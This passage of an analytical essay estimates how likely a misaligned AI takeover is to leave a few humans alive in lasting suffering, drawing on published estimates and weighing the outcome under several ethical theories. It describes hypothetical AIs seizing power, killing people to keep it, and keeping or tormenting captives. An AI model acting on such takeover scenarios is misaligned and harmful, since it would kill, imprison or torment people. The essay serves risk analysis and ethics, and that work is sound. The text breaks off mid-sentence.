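Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025) contains the most detailed guesses. Assuming that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power, he puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent and expects about 50 per cent of the people alive at the time to die. The second number is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Some takeovers might kill everyone and others almost no one, so it doesn't mean that a typical takeover would kill half of humanity.

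Greenblatt gets the 25 per cent by adding up the ways in which everyone could die:

| Cause | Chance of extinction, given a takeover |
|---|---|
| The AIs' industry destroys what people need to live | 15% |
| The AIs kill everyone in order to win or keep power | 5% |
| The AIs want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing | 4% |

The 15 per cent for industry starts from a short calculation. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive, either because they cared a little or because somebody else would reward them. He gives about a 20 per cent chance that a slight reason would not be enough, for instance because the AIs were impatient or racing one another. The chance that they have a slight reason and act on it is therefore

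0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68,

or about 70 per cent. He raises this a little, because the AIs might care about people a good deal (he gives that 30 per cent) or might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25 per cent chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, including the 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. He doesn't explain how he arrives at the 15.

Greenblatt is even less sure how many people the takeover itself would kill, which could be most of humanity or almost no one. A weaker AI would have to kill more people to be confident of winning, and other AIs might kill many in failed takeover attempts. But an AI might want human allies for a while. He gives an 8 per cent chance that AIs' desire to see people dead causes a great many deaths, and the 4 per cent in the table is half of that.

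These numbers give little information about how likely a world with only a handful of survivors is. In the closest scenario, which has an estimated 10 per cent chance, industry kills a large share of humanity but not everyone. This scenario contributes about 7 percentage points to Greenblatt's expected death toll, so on average about 70 per cent of people would die in it, leaving around 2.5 billion alive.

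### What counts as dead

Greenblatt defines death unusually broadly. He counts a person as dead if an AI changes them without their informed consent in a way they would consider about as bad as death, or worse. A person also counts as dead if the AI turns them into somebody very different, or if it uploads them and they would not accept this on reflection, perhaps because they hate what happens to them afterward. By extinction, he means that the takeover causes every human to be dead in this sense within 300 years.

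If an AI scanned a thousand people, killed everybody else and ran the scans in torment, humanity would be extinct by Greenblatt's definition. His 25 per cent could therefore include some of the outcomes that people fear more than extinction. An AI could also torture survivors without altering them, and Greenblatt notes that people could meet fates as bad as death, or worse, that he doesn't count as death. So his 50 per cent isn't the share of people who would fare well.

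Other definitions also group small numbers of survivors with other outcomes. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament counts a fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction, so a lone survivor and a thousand captives would both qualify. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, distinguishes extinction from "near-extinction", in which the human population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years. But it counts both as existential risks, along with a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices, and estimates a single probability for all three.

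### Everyone, or nearly everyone?

An earlier comment by Greenblatt, under *But why would the AI kill us?*, does separate total from near-total killing. He gave a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned AI that had taken over would kill more than 99 per cent of people. If it did, he thought there was a two-thirds chance that it would kill literally everyone. The chance that it kills more than 99 per cent but leaves somebody alive is then

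0.5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.17,

or about 17 per cent.

This is probably the closest published guess at the chance of a few survivors, but it is much broader. The 17 per cent covers any number of survivors from one to 82 million (one per cent of humanity), whether they hid successfully or the AI decided to keep them.

Greenblatt soon moved away from these numbers. When somebody asked why he put near-total killing as high as 50 per cent, he replied that he was feeling more like a third that day. He later edited the comment to say that mass death now seemed notably less likely, with perhaps a 40 per cent chance that the AI kills more than half of humanity and a 20 per cent chance that it kills more than 99 per cent. If he still thought that two thirds of the cases above 99 per cent were extinctions, that would imply about 13 per cent for extinction and 7 per cent for near-total killing with survivors. The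 13 per cent is about half the figure for extinction in his notes. His definitions may explain part of the gap, because in the comment he did not count an AI freezing everyone's brains and reviving them later as killing. But he called the numbers extremely rough, so they could easily be off by a factor of two.

In the same discussion, Christiano said that the chance of a takeover involving billions of deaths was "more like a 50% than a 99% chance".

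In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, though they don't claim to be certain. They compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend but leave them paralysed from the neck down, and nobody would mention that while trying to stop them. They don't estimate how likely it is that some people survive, but they expect most of those outcomes to be catastrophes too. Their confidence depends on the assumption that AIs would have no reason to spare anyone, which Christiano and Greenblatt dispute.

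Polls don't settle how likely this outcome is. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, is unusual in listing separate options for a suffering catastrophe, for extinction, and for an AI that keeps about a thousand people in a space station forever. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can do.) But readers picked the mildest outcome they would still call doom and didn't estimate how likely each one was. Only 12 people answered a further question about the chance that AGI would cause mass loss of life, and their median answer was 15 per cent. The organiser notes that a much larger survey of AI experts did not separate extinction from disempowerment.

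One reader of the poll objected that in-between outcomes such as the space station are unstable, arguing that people end up dead once they are powerless, worthless and in the way. The organiser replied that people have spared many species that are small obstacles to them.

In *How likely are s-risks*, a forum user asked how likely suffering risks are compared with extinction. The main reply described a "common attitude" that they are very unlikely compared with either extinction or successful alignment, and are somewhat neglected as a result. The person who replied was then asked for even a rough figure, such as one in a thousand or one in a million, but did not give one. *Varieties of doom* says its writer used to give friends a "p(doom)", or probability of doom, of 12 per cent, but stopped giving a number in public because people use "doom" for at least seven different things, some milder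 than death and some worse.

### A chain of conditions

Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity by splitting the question into steps and estimating each one on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have failed. We can use the same method to estimate the chance that a few people survive and are tormented. Five conditions must all be met, and each estimate in the table assumes that the conditions above it are met. The numbers in the last column are invented.

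| Condition | Closest published estimate | Invented number |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI takes over | Many, from under 1% to over 20% | 20% |
| Somebody survives, but no more than 10,000 people | None; Greenblatt's comment implies 17% for anything up to 82 million | 2% |
| The AI keeps them on purpose | None | 50% |
| Their lives are worse than death | None | 5% |
| They live like this for more than a century | None | 50% |

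Only the first condition has estimates that measure roughly the right thing, and even those differ widely. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* quotes Christiano's guess of 22 per cent for an AI takeover and the researcher Ben Garfinkel's estimate of 0.4 per cent for existential risk by 2070 from AI that seeks power. The two men were answering slightly different questions, but the gap is still very large.

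We have at best a loose analogy for the second condition. *Varieties of doom* looks at what happened to American horses after cars and tractors replaced them. There were about 26.5 million around 1920 and 6.7 million in 2023, about a quarter as many, after a century in which hardly anyone needed a horse. A proportional fall would return the population of the United States to its 1906 level. A species can therefore lose its economic value without dwindling to a few individuals, but an AI might not like people the way people liked horses.

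Soares gave a chance of at least one in 1,000 that an AI keeps people but warps them, a scenario close to the third condition. However, he was not talking about a small group, and he didn't say whether the warped people would suffer.

With the invented numbers, the probability of the whole chain is

0.2 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.00005,

or 1 in 20,000. If the AI picked a thousand people at random, the chance that any particular person would be one of them, and would suffer for more than a century, would be about 1 in 160 billion.

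Suppose that the second and fourth numbers are each ten times too low. There is then a 20 per cent chance that only a few people survive a takeover, and a 50 per cent chance that the lives of people kept on purpose are worse than death. The answer rises to 1 in 200. If both numbers are instead ten times too high, it falls to 1 in 2 million. The highest answer is 10,000 times the lowest, although only two of the five numbers have changed. Nobody has evidence that would fix the second or fourth number to within a factor of ten, so nobody can justify a precise probability for this outcome.

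A chain like this can also make an outcome seem less likely than it is. Multiplying five fractions gives a small number even if each is fairly large, and people easily forget to raise the later fractions after assuming that the earlier steps happened. For instance, an AI that wants somebody to suffer will also want to keep them alive, so the last number should be close to 100 per cent. If the suffering is a by-product of an experiment that ends after a week, it should be close to zero. Some routes to the same result don't fit the chain. For example, an AI might kill everyone, find years later that it has a use for people, and run a few of the scans it had stored.

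Cappelen and colleagues ask optimists to estimate the probability of each way humanity might survive AI. They argue that nobody could rule out a significant risk from AI without being unreasonably confident in some of these ways. It would also be useful to estimate separately how likely an AI is to keep a few people alive for each reason it might have, but no one seems to have tried this.

### Would the survivors suffer?

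The usual reason for thinking terrible outcomes unlikely is that hardly any goals call for them. A commenter in the forum discussion *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* argues that an AI goal picked at random would have only a tiny chance of leading to either an astronomically good future or an astronomically bad one, but that many capable people are working toward the good future and nobody is working toward the bad one. The commenter adds that there are reasonable counterarguments, including the danger of a reversed sign.

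An AI with a random goal would very rarely keep people in lasting torment, but torment could still be a serious danger for anyone who survived. Most random goals have nothing to do with people, and an AI with such a goal would kill everyone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that of a thousand possible AIs, 980 kill everyone, 15 keep some people in tolerable conditions, and five keep some people in misery. The chance of misery is only half a per cent overall, but for someone whom an AI has kept alive, it is five in 20, or 25 per cent.

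There are several reasons to expect survivors to suffer. People need many things to live well, including health, company, freedom and something to do, but an AI would have to supply only those that its own goal required. The main reply in *How likely are s-risks* also suggests that people feel pain more strongly than pleasure, because a crippling injury could end an ancestor's chances of having children, while a single pleasurable experience improved them only slightly. If so, an AI that paid no attention to how people felt would be more likely to make them miserable than happy. Finally, an AI that needed someone alive would have a reason to prevent their suicide, so the person could not escape a life that had become unbearable.

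Some people, including Elon Musk, have suggested making AI safe by making it curious about humanity. The person who wrote that reply worries that curiosity alone would extend to suffering as much as to joy, and is particularly worried about a sadistic human controlling an obedient superintelligence. The victims would be no better off in that case, but it would not be a takeover by a misaligned AI, so it falls outside the chain.

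However, an AI could keep people comfortable using almost none of its resources, and few of its possible reasons for keeping them require pain. Some, such as slight kindness or the hope of a reward, are also reasons to treat them well. Greenblatt considers such motives much more likely than hostile ones, guessing that there is an 85 per cent chance of at least a slight reason to keep people alive and an 8 per cent chance of hostile motives that cause a great many deaths.

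A kind AI would usually spare everyone, so if an AI kept only a few people, kindness would become a less likely explanation, and research or threats more likely ones. Greenblatt thinks that threats in particular would probably lead to fates worse than death. However, an AI that cared about people a little might also leave only a small group alive. It might kill nearly everyone in a war while it was still weak, then look after the survivors once it was safe.

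How much the survivors suffered would also matter. Many people who spend years in prison or in constant pain still want to live, so a life has to be very bad to be worse than death. An AI that was only careless might leave its captives bored, lonely and sedated without making their lives that bad. Greenblatt expects that if AIs picked up odd goals about humans in training, the result might be somewhat bad on balance, but probably much less bad than if an AI were trying to cause as much suffering as possible. Lives worse than death seem most likely where the AI causes pain on purpose, as with a threat, or where its work causes pain constantly, as with some experiments. Nobody knows how often an AI would keep people for reasons like these. Someone who thinks the usual reason would be mild kindness could defend the 5 per cent in the table, while someone who thinks it would be research or threats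 could defend 50 per cent.

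## Is keeping a few people in suffering worse than killing everyone?

One person suffering for a billion years goes through a billion person-years of suffering. The 8.2 billion people alive today live that many person-years in about 45 days. This comparison doesn't make the suffering any easier for the victim, but it explains why a lone sufferer is hard to count as an s-risk.

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, use the older definition, which requires vastly more suffering than has occurred on Earth so far. They mention that people slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food in 2012. If each animal had lived for only a month, together they would have lived for more than five billion years. So if their lives were as bad as the captive's, one year of farming would involve over five times the suffering of the captive's billion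 years.

The captive's suffering could still reach that scale if it lasted longer or were far more intense, or if the AI copied the captive. A million copies of one upload would experience a billion person-years in a thousand years. An AI could also run an upload faster than a living brain, as Matt does to Greta in the *Black Mirror* story. At a million times normal speed, the upload would experience a billion years in a thousand calendar years. The calculations below therefore count years as the victim experiences them.

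### Why most of the suffering would probably be digital

Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a trillion of those minds were in agony, there would be ten trillion victims around that star. That is more than a thousand times the number of people alive now, and therefore far more than any group of human captives.

An AI might create such minds because pain is useful. Pain probably evolved to guide behaviour, perhaps because it was the simplest way to do so. An AI that built worker robots or software agents might use pain for the same reason. Sotala and Gloor call the victims "suffering subroutines".

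They add a reason why such workers might feel pain but very little pleasure. According to one theory in psychology, negative emotions push an animal towards a particular response, as fear does towards escape, while positive emotions encourage open-ended play, through which the animal builds skills, friendships and other resources. An AI that wanted to stay in control might want workers who avoid mistakes, but have no wish for them to build resources of their own.

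All of this depends on how simple a mind can be and still suffer. If very simple programs can suffer, a careless AI might create enormous numbers of victims, but there might be few or none if suffering requires something more specific, such as a certain kind of self-model. Sotala and Gloor call this a major open question.

An AI could create suffering digital minds after killing everyone, or keep ten people captive and never create any. The digital victims are therefore mostly irrelevant to whether extinction is better or worse than a few captives. They matter only if the AI needs the captives to make them, for instance by scanning and copying a captive's brain.

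### Once the takeover has happened

Suppose an AI has taken over and killed everyone except 1,000 people. Would it be better or worse if it killed them too? The other 8.2 billion people are dead either way, so their deaths don't affect the answer. Someone who judges outcomes by adding up everyone's welfare only needs to know whether the survivors' remaining lives are good or bad on balance. If they are bad, extinction is better, however many survivors there are.

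Sotala and Gloor illustrate this with a simplified sum that counts a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1, and never existing as 0. If unhappy people outnumber happy ones, the total is negative, and the outcome is worse than one in which nobody exists. They call this a "net suffering outcome". A world whose last inhabitant is miserable would qualify, even though it contains far less suffering than today's world.

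Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a life is worth living. In a survey that Sotala and Gloor cite, most hospital patients with severe illnesses rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. But the patients were mostly imagining these conditions rather than living with them. Some people choose euthanasia in countries that allow it, which is better evidence that states worse than death exist.

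On the other hand, people living in slums in Calcutta reported more satisfaction with their lives in one study than outsiders might expect. One mother who had lost two daughters still took joy in her son, her marriage and her daily prayers. But the study mostly measured satisfaction, which isn't the same as feeling good from day to day. Captives who had company and something to do might likewise think their lives worth living, though captives under constant torture would not.

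Many philosophers think survival matters mainly because of what the survivors might do next. For this reason, Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, thought losing everyone would be much worse than losing 99 per cent of people. If humanity's whole possible history were compressed into a day, he wrote, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second.

Parfit expected two groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of the happiness that future people could have had. Others, who care less about the sum of happiness than about achievements in science, the arts and the struggle for a just world, would regret that the greatest achievements would never happen.

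Since captives can't rebuild civilisation, neither group has much reason to prefer a few captives to extinction. An AI that kept a whole society captive might let its members write music or study mathematics, which would preserve something the second group values, but keeping a handful of people in torment would preserve nothing that either group values. In Parfit's comparison, the great loss would come in going from 99 per cent dead with free survivors to 99 per cent dead with captive survivors.

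### What people say about near-extinction

Most people don't share Parfit's view when they first hear the question. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 per cent. They used 80 per cent because recovery seemed more plausible than after Parfit's 99. People who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent or between 80 and 100. The researchers counted anyone who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

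Other groups saw different versions of the question. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version of the question | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder about long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
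| It kills people, but any survivors eventually recover and reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and forget about the future. More people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, or when humans became sterile instead of dying, although the sterility result in the US sample could have been due to chance. Describing a wonderful future had a much larger effect. Among people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 24 out of 28 found extinction uniquely bad even without a description of the future.

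None of the versions involved survivors who could never recover. Participants who chose the second difference because they cared about the future should think permanent captivity almost as bad as extinction, or worse if the captives suffer. Participants who were thinking of the victims might see the captives' suffering as one more harm on top of the deaths. It would be easy to test these predictions by adding permanent captivity as a fourth outcome.

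More recent surveys suggest that people care about both suffering and loss. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that about two thirds of participants in the United States and 70 per cent in China thought extinction within the next century would be bad. Roughly a fifth to a quarter thought it would be neither good nor bad. Participants considered a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they thought even a painless one would be bad.

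### Before any takeover

The deaths of 8.2 billion people no longer drop out of the sum if the takeover can still be prevented. Extinction would cost everyone the good years they had left. A takeover with tormented survivors would cost almost as many good years and add the survivors' suffering. For anyone who adds up welfare, the second outcome is always worse. How much worse depends on the amount of suffering, which is

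*s* × *k* × *T*.

Here *k* is the number of survivors, *T* is the number of years each one suffers, and *s* is the intensity of the suffering. A year of suffering at intensity *s* is as bad as *s* ordinary good years are good, so one year at an intensity of 1,000 cancels out 1,000 good years.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the average remaining life of people alive now at about 40 years. (He subtracts a median age of a little over 30 from a life expectancy of roughly 73, and rounds.) Extinction would therefore destroy about

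8.2 × 10⁹ × 40 ≈ 3.3 × 10¹¹

good years. The survivors' suffering is as bad as everybody else's deaths when *s* × *k* × *T* equals this number. At that point, sparing the survivors their torment would be worth as much as preventing all the deaths. With one survivor and an intensity of 1, it takes 330 billion years, about 24 times the present age of the universe. With 1,000 survivors and an intensity of 1,000, it takes 330,000 years.

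Adding future generations makes the loss much larger. Schubert and colleagues quote Bostrom's 2013 estimate, which he considered conservative, that humanity's future could contain at least 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length. At 73 years each, these lives would total 7.3 × 10¹⁷ years, over two million times the loss to people alive now. The last two columns of the table show how long the suffering would have to last in each case.

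| Survivors or copies | Intensity | Counting only people alive now | Counting 10¹⁶ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 330 billion years | 730,000 trillion years |
| 1 | 1,000 | 330 million years | 730 trillion years |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 330,000 years | 730 billion years |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 330 years | 730 million years |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 | 3 hours | 730 years |

Brief suffering for a few people would fall far below these figures. If an AI tortured 1,000 people at an intensity of 1,000 for a week and then killed them, the torture would add as much harm as about 480 deaths. That would be an atrocity, but it would barely change the total harm of a catastrophe that killed more than eight billion people.

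Copying changes the result far more than anything else. The bottom row needs only a trillion copies, a tenth of the victims in the earlier example of a single star. But an outcome with that many copies of people suffering is an s-risk in the usual sense, rather than a case of a few survivors.

The last column also assumes that humanity would certainly have its long future if it avoided the takeover, but it might destroy itself in some other way. If the chance of a long future were only one per cent, the loss would be a hundred times smaller, and so would the times in the column. But 10¹⁶ is tiny compared with the number of digital minds some writers expect, and including them would make the times much longer.

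### How bad can a year be?

The result depends heavily on the intensity *s*, which nobody knows how to measure. If someone with 40 good years ahead had to be tortured first, at an intensity of 1,000, about 15 days of torture would cancel out all 40 years, and a painless death now would be just as good. Many people would say that the worst tortures are at least that bad. Some say they would not accept a week of such torture for any amount of happiness, however long it lasted.

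Sotala and Gloor cite a large psychology review which concluded that bad events affect people more strongly than good ones. On average, people never fully recover from disability, widowhood or divorce, while the happiness that comes from a marriage or a new job fades almost completely. This suggests that *s* can be above 1, but we can't infer from such ordinary misfortunes whether it can reach 1,000 or a million.

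Carl Shulman, whose argument Sotala and Gloor discuss, argues that an advanced civilisation that designed minds from scratch could arrange matter to produce as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible per unit of energy. If the two are equally easy to produce, the worst agony is no stronger than the best bliss, and the asymmetry between them in humans today is an accident of how our brains evolved. Even a slight preference for kindness could then leave the universe with more happiness than suffering.

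Shulman's symmetry would make the unhappy future count for less in the overall sum, but it would do little for the human captives. They would still have evolved brains, or copies of them, and the AI would be comparing their pain with other people's ordinary pleasures. Technology could make their situation worse, since Sotala and Gloor think it might create states of mind worse than any a biological brain can now experience.

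Both sides also have to decide how much to trust human reactions. Animals usually want to go on living even when they risk terrible pain. People who give priority to suffering tend to dismiss this as an instinct that evolution would have produced whether or not life was worth living. Christiano has replied that people's horror at intense pain also evolved, so it is no better a guide to what matters. He thought there was probably more than a 25 per cent chance that a given amount of resources could produce as much good as bad.

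The average over this uncertainty depends on the unit you count in. Suppose you think *s* is equally likely to be 1 or 1,000. If you count in good years, it takes 500.5 of them on average to offset a year of agony. If you count in years of agony, a good year offsets either one year or a thousandth of a year, which averages to about half a year, so it takes only about two good years to offset a year of agony. The same beliefs give answers that differ by a factor of about 250. Someone who says that agony is a thousand times worse "in expectation" has therefore chosen a unit, often without noticing.

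### If all happiness and suffering count equally

Total utilitarians want the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering, no matter who experiences it or when. They would think extinction better than a takeover that leaves a few people in misery. But before a takeover, they would worry far more about losing the future than about the captives, unless the AI made enormous numbers of copies of them.

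Sotala and Gloor point out that under classical utilitarianism, a future with 10²⁰ miserable people is as bad as one with 10²⁰ happy people is good. A utilitarian may accept a great deal of suffering if it makes even more happiness possible. By this reasoning, a future with a thousand tormented captives in a galaxy full of happy minds would still be very good. Many people find that conclusion repugnant, which is one reason they look for another view.

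Theories that value more than pleasure lead to similar conclusions about the captives, because a person in constant agony gets almost nothing they want and barely flourishes. The theories differ mainly over survivors who are comfortable but powerless. Someone who cares only about pleasure might be fairly content with how the "pets" in LessWrong's example live, while someone who cares about freedom and achievement would think they had lost most of what makes a human life good.

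### If only people who exist now count

Some people think it matters to make people happy but not to create more happy people. On this view, extinction is bad because it kills people who wanted to live, and the 10¹⁶ future lives don't count, so the captives' suffering only has to outweigh the deaths. With 1,000 captives at an intensity of 1,000, that takes 330,000 years instead of 730 billion.

Copies and descendants are a problem for this view. If an AI bred captives for a million years, nearly all the victims would be people who don't exist today. Someone who strictly counted only existing people would have to ignore them, which hardly anyone is willing to do. Many therefore treat creating miserable people as bad and creating happy people as neutral. Sotala and Gloor note that philosophers have found it remarkably hard to turn this idea into an acceptable theory.

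Bostrom's 2026 paper applies a view of this kind to the question of when to build superintelligence. In his simplest model, people can launch it now or never. If they never do, they have 40 years left on average. If they do and it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With *x* as the probability of that, launching increases life expectancy when

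(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. Later versions of the model allow for safety research, impatience and the quality of life, and often recommend a delay of some years.

A reader objected that the model leaves out a fourth possibility, in which AI makes things much worse than killing everyone. The reader's example was large numbers of people in servitude with no escape, possibly under powerful humans whose AI obeys only them. Another reader thought Bostrom had omitted such outcomes on purpose. Bostrom sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, including aliens, trade between superintelligences and the moral status of digital minds.

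That would exclude several of the reasons an AI might have for keeping people, such as selling them to aliens, but not the possibility of living captives in a shelter, which is no stranger than a cure for ageing. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that deciding which timing is best overall would require considering other important factors. He told critics that he doesn't claim the view he applied is the right one.

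How much the omission matters depends on how many people the AI keeps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that launching brings a 40 per cent chance of success, a 50 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance that an AI keeps 1,000 people for 330,000 years at an intensity of 1,000. Success contributes 0.4 × 1,400 = 560 years to each person's expected future. The captives' torment, averaged over everyone alive, equals a loss of 40 good years per person, so a 10 per cent chance of it subtracts four. That leaves 556 years, far more than the 40 years without superintelligence.

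If the AI instead keeps everybody for 1,400 years, the 10 per cent chance takes away 140 years at an intensity of 1, and launching still looks worthwhile. At an intensity of 4, it takes away all 560 years, and people would be better off with their ordinary 40. The reader's objection is therefore strong against a model that ignores mass servitude. Leaving out a small group of captives makes little difference unless their suffering is far longer or more intense than in this example.

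But those averages don't show that a thousand people would bear all the harm. Prioritarians think that helping someone matters more the worse off that person is, so they would give the captives' suffering extra weight. If they counted each year of agony ten times, then after 33,000 years the captives' suffering would be as bad as everyone's deaths.

### If suffering matters more than happiness

People with a suffering-focused ethics care less about the good years that extinction would destroy, and some don't count them at all. Followers of Epicurus and many Buddhists have seen happiness as only the absence of suffering. Sotala and Gloor illustrate the idea with discomforts such as hunger, boredom and uncomfortable shoes, which people forget for a while when they feel pleasure or deep calm. If that is all pleasure does, creating a new happy person achieves nothing, because someone who doesn't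 yet exist has no suffering to relieve.

For someone who thinks happiness counts for nothing, a painless extinction would clearly be better than one tormented survivor. But a takeover would probably not be painless. Suppose each of the 8.2 billion victims suffered as intensely as a captive for a week, from hunger, burns or disease, before dying. That would be about 160 million person-years of suffering. A single captive would have to suffer for 160 million years to match it, or a thousand captives for 160,000 years each. So even on this view, the suffering of a few captives doesn't automatically outweigh everyone else's.

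Antinatalists go further, according to *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts, 2025). They think it is better for humans to go extinct than to survive for a very long time, even if all the additional people would be happy and would make nobody else worse off. An antinatalist would certainly prefer extinction to a population of miserable captives. But they need not welcome a takeover, since they can think it terrible to be killed even if they think it fine never to be born.

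Parfit found a problem with a less extreme version, in which extra happiness eventually stops adding much value but extra suffering never stops making things worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that happiness in the universe can add at most 100 points at any one time and that each person in agony subtracts one. A planet with ten billion happy people and one person in agony scores about 99. A thousand identical planets score 100 − 1,000 = −900. The view therefore implies that planets that are each good on their own are a disaster together. Parfit called this kind of result absurd and rejected the view.

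### If nothing outweighs extreme agony

Others think that pain beyond a certain level can't be outweighed. In their view, no number of headaches is as bad as one person being tortured, and no amount of happiness can make up for the torture. Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" describes a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child, and some of its people leave rather than accept this.

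A lone survivor matters more on this view than on any other. If the survivor's pain is above the threshold, a single day of it makes the outcome worse than a painless extinction, so there is no break-even time to calculate. The size of the lost future, whether 10¹⁶ lives or 10⁵⁰, doesn't change this.

But some of the people who die in a takeover would also suffer extreme agony, if only for minutes, so both outcomes would contain pain above the line. Choosing which to prevent would again require some way to compare many short agonies with one long one, such as adding up the time people spend in agony. By that measure, a billion years of one captive's agony might well outweigh the agony of those deaths, but a week of it would not.

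The usual argument against the view that no number of mild pains can be worse than agony proceeds by small steps. One person in agony for a year seems less bad than a thousand people in slightly milder pain, and that seems less bad than a million people in pain that is slightly milder again. After enough steps the pain is only a headache, so the argument concludes that a vast number of headaches is worse than the agony. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say which step is wrong, or give up the idea that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

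The view that no benefit can outweigh extreme agony also has trouble with risk. Almost everything people do, even driving to a concert, carries some tiny chance of causing somebody such agony. If the view is right and a small chance of agony counts in proportion to its probability, nobody could justify the trip. People who hold this view can avoid that conclusion by ignoring very small probabilities. But the chance that an AI will keep a few people in torment may also be very small, in which case they would have to ignore it too.

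### If harms to different people don't add up

Some philosophers refuse to add up harms across people, since nobody experiences the total. They instead compare what each person stands to lose. Someone who dies in the takeover loses about 40 good years. A captive who suffers for a billion years has a far stronger complaint than any one of the 8.2 billion people who die, and the number of deaths doesn't make any individual's complaint stronger. After a takeover, it would clearly be better for this captive to die.

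Before a takeover, the same reasoning seems to imply that preventing one person's torment matters more than saving everyone else's life. Few people can accept this. The reasoning would also mean that rescuers should spare one stranger a slightly worse death rather than save a city.

People who believe in rights can avoid that conclusion, because an AI violates a person's rights whether it kills or imprisons them. Sotala and Gloor add that a captive who can't escape suffering even by dying loses any meaningful control over their own life. But rights alone don't determine how to weigh one such captive against billions of killings.

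Another way to avoid it is to compare people's prospects before anyone knows whom the AI will keep. Suppose it picks one of 8.2 billion people at random and makes that person suffer for a billion years at an intensity of 1. Each person's share of that risk equals about 45 days of suffering, while being killed takes 40 years of life from each person. Everybody therefore has a much stronger complaint about being killed, and the lone survivor becomes the main concern only if the suffering is more than about 330 times as long or as intense. But if the AI's goal refers to one particular person, nobody else shares the risk, and that person can fairly complain about the whole billion years.

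## Should the possibility change priorities in reducing AI risk?

Althaus and Gloor think that anyone who gives suffering special weight should work on s-risks before extinction, and that many other people should take s-risks more seriously than they do now. Their case starts from what they call a normative exchange rate, which is the amount of happiness a person thinks would make up for a given amount of suffering. Let *H* be the happiness and *S* the suffering that someone expects in the future if humanity survives, and let *e* be that person's exchange rate. By their own values, preventing extinction improves the future only if

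*H* > *eS*.

Some prominent effective altruists told Althaus and Gloor that they expected the future to contain about a million times as much happiness as suffering. At that ratio, anyone whose exchange rate (the units of happiness needed to outweigh one unit of suffering) is below a million should want humanity to survive. Althaus and Gloor also expect more happiness than suffering, plausibly quite a bit more, but they think a million to one is far too optimistic. If the ratio were ten to one, someone with an exchange rate of 100 would expect survival to do more harm than good. Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying more tickets in a lottery where some of the prizes are terrible, and they say suffering-focused people should try to remove the terrible prizes.

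Althaus and Gloor also argue that s-risks deserve priority because of their scale and neglect. Settling space could create so many minds that even a small share living in misery would be an enormous number. Yet few people work on this, perhaps because it is depressing to think about, while work against extinction also appeals to people's wish to save themselves and their families. The only organisation they knew of that focused mainly on s-risks was their own. They add that avoiding the worst futures may be easier than reaching the best ones, since a utopia requires getting nearly everything right.

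### How much of this applies to a few survivors?

The argument from scale mostly fails for a few captives. Even at an intensity of 1,000, a thousand captives would have to suffer for 730 billion years to outweigh a future with 10¹⁶ good lives, so adding them to *S* hardly changes the comparison.

The captives also belong to a different future from the one in the inequality, because they exist only if an AI takes over. Preventing a pandemic or a nuclear war does make such a takeover slightly more likely, since people must survive long enough to build the AI. Someone who cared only about suffering might therefore have doubts about pandemic preparedness. Althaus and Gloor advise such people not to fight others' efforts to keep humanity alive. They recommend cooperation, partly because people's values differ and partly because both groups want to stop the future from going badly by default.

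The argument from neglect applies better to the case of a few survivors, because people who study s-risks mostly think about vast numbers of digital minds, and people who study extinction mostly assume that nobody will be left. But a neglected problem is only worth working on if there is something useful to do about it.

Some of the work proposed in DiGiovanni's guide would apply. DiGiovanni favours targeted projects over broad ones where the targeted ones are less likely to backfire by changing many things at once. Targeted projects include designing AIs that are less prone to destructive conflict or near misses, and improving security inside AI labs. Broader projects, such as promoting moral norms against risking large-scale suffering, could improve a wider range of futures.

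### Preventing a takeover prevents both

A misaligned AI has to gain power before it can kill everyone or keep captives, so preventing a takeover prevents both. In the invented chain of probabilities used earlier, the chance of a takeover was 20 per cent, and one takeover in 4,000 ended with a few people in lasting torment. Suppose there would be 1,000 of them, and that nearly everyone else would die in any takeover. Now compare two projects that cost the same:

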